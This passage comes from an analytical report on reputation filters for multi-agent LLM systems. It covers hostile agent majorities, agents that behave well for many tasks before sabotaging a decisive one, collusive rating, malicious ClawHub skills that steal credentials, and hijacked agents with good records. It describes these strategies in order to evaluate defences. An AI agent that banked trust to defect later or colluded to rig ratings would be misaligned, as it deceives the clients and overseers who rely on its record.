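| 12 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| 18 | 88.3% | 92.9% | 66.2% | 70.5% |

The gain is 1.5 to 4.6 percentage points. The "malicious" agents behaved just like incompetent ones, so the test shows that the filter can find weak agents but not whether it can find cunning ones.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, made hostile agents the majority, with three in a team of five. An outside judge, GPT-4o mini, grades the team's answer from −1 to 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Each agent's score is then multiplied by

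1 + η × *contribution* × *grade*,

where η sets how fast scores change. An agent that did much to shape a bad answer loses the most. A coordinating model sees the scores when it combines the agents' answers.

Adding the scores to the coordinator raised the accuracy of a team of small Qwen2.5 agents on school maths from 65% to 75.5%. The scores also raised accuracy in most other combinations of model, task and team structure, but lowered it by 7 points in one. On school maths, a plain majority vote did better than the scores.

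### Bad majorities

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that when the coordinator used the scores, its accuracy on mathematics and statistics questions stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile. Without the scores, its accuracy never rose above 24%.

The scores could still work when most of the team was hostile because the judge was outside the team and stronger than its members. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced the judge with a small Llama model, the Qwen team's accuracy on school maths fell by 54%. They concede that someone with a good enough judge might do better to give the judge the task directly. Their adversaries were also unusually easy to deal with, because honest agents sometimes persuaded them to accept the right answer.

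Lou and colleagues didn't test whether a hostile majority could take over their filter, but one probably could, because the filter has no outside judge. It weights each worker's ratings by *e* to the power of *r*, where *r* is the worker's reputation, from 0 to 1. Ratings from a worker with a perfect reputation therefore count at most 2.7 times as much as ratings from a worker with none. All workers count equally at the start, so a majority could rate each other highly and honest workers poorly, and make the gap in reputation permanent.

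### Agents that wait for the decisive task

A patient cheat can also get past this filter. Once a worker's reputation reaches 0.9, the core agent hires it without checking its reputation again. A worker rated 0.9 on every job reaches that threshold after 18 good jobs and can sabotage the nineteenth.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack on teams of ten agents. Three malicious agents behaved well for 30 tasks, then began to attack. The system, also called MiniRep, combines each agent's record with a check of its current answer. A small verifier model estimates whether the answer is correct, and the system compares the answer with those of the other agents. If an answer looks suspicious, the system sharply reduces its weight, however good the agent's record. It also limits the influence of agents that share a model, so that three equally weighted copies count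 only 1.11 times as much as one.

The researchers compared MiniRep with seven alternatives, including the Beta score and EigenTrust, in eight programming tests with delayed attacks. MiniRep beat the best alternative by one to three points in five tests, tied in two and lost by three points in one. Its lead was larger on hard maths problems, where it averaged 62.0% across all kinds of attack and the best alternative averaged 54.4%. But it led by almost as much (66.8% to 59.3%) when nobody attacked, so most of the lead seems to come from picking better answers in general. The researchers also set MiniRep to flag at most 30% of the answers as suspicious, which was exactly the share of agents that were malicious. A real delegator wouldn't know that share.

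*DART* (2026) tests a system that removes agents for bad conduct. Three malicious agents received 12.4% of all tasks in the first 50 rounds, before the system had removed the last of them. The two that mixed some honest work with their attacks lost their reputations more slowly. The system caught over 99% of the corrupted work, but a filter that needs several offences to identify a malicious agent can't protect a client whose only important job is the first one the agent corrupts.

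Hidden tests could make it harder for an agent to save its cheating for a real task, because it may not be able to tell which tasks are tests. In a defence that Abedini and colleagues propose, the system's owner regularly gives agents questions with known answers and sets their influence by the results. They report that this limited attackers' influence without harming cooperation. But an agent could probably recognise a $500 order as real, and there is no known answer to check the importer's $23 judgement against.

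### Harmful skills in OpenClaw's store

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. It gains new abilities by installing "skills", packages of instructions and code, from a public store called ClawHub. In early 2026 the security firm Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then in the store, with help from an OpenClaw agent. Koi found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which used fake installation requirements to plant the same password-stealing program, according to The Hacker News (2026).

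Later counts were higher. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that Koi's total rose to 824 as the store grew. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security company, Antiy, had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. These figures cover skills on offer and do not measure how many agents installed them or what the agents' owners lost.

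The attackers gained trust by exploiting the signals that users and agents rely on. They gave malicious skills names that resembled popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings, which put them above genuine alternatives. Once installed, the skills collected passwords, access keys and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

Reputation could hardly have deterred them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains that a publisher needed only a short file and an account more than a week old, with no proof of identity. In the terms used earlier, *L* (the loss from being caught) was close to zero, so *g* < *p* × *L* would not have held even if detection had been certain. The twelve accounts also looked the same in advance as those of honest newcomers.

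Some of the danger came from carelessness, which no penalty for theft would have prevented. The security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills and found that 283 exposed passwords or access keys, according to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026).

Digital Applied also reports that the store responded by partnering with VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many malware scanners. This should catch known malicious programs, but *ClawHub Security Signals* found that VirusTotal and two other ways of checking skills often gave conflicting verdicts. A skill can do harm through plain-language instructions that the agent follows, so the study argues that scanners must examine a skill's purpose and the data it moves as well as its code.

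Installing a skill is riskier than hiring a separate sub-agent. Unit 42 explains that nothing isolates a skill from the agent's authority, so a malicious one can act through every account the agent is logged in to. If the importer's assistant bought harvest figures from a separate data agent with no permissions, that agent could send false figures but couldn't read the importer's passwords. A malicious skill installed to provide the same figures could do both.

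### A hijacked agent with a good record

A hijacker can take over an agent that already has a good reputation, instead of faking one as the store's attackers did. Suppose the research agent has worked honestly for years, and its owner would lose $10,000 in deposits and future business if it stole from a client. The importer's files are worth $2,000 to a thief, so the owner has no reason to let the agent steal them. But an attacker who spends $200 to hijack the agent and steal the files gains $1,800, while the owner loses $10,000. A larger deposit would add to the owner's loss without reducing the attacker's gain.

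A good record makes an agent more profitable to hijack. Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, under which highly rated agents work with little supervision, and a hijacker would inherit that freedom. An attacker wouldn't spend $200 to control a newcomer that can take only $10 jobs.

Penalizing the owner can still encourage better security, as liability for leaked files can, but only if clients trace the theft to the agent and the owner can pay. Better security can't remove all the risk, because a research agent has to read text written by strangers.

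An attacker may not need to hijack the highly rated agent. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attacks that compromise a poorly rated agent whose output a highly rated one uses. The importer would see the research agent's excellent score but wouldn't know that the shipping figures came from a compromised data agent, because the score is based on finished briefings and doesn't show who supplied the figures for this one.

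The agent's record can also mislead after the attack, because its rating still reflects what the attacker did. Once the owner has regained control and fixed the weakness, the agent may be as reliable as before. A market that restores the rating quickly helps honest victims, but it also helps any owner who steals and then blames a hijacker.
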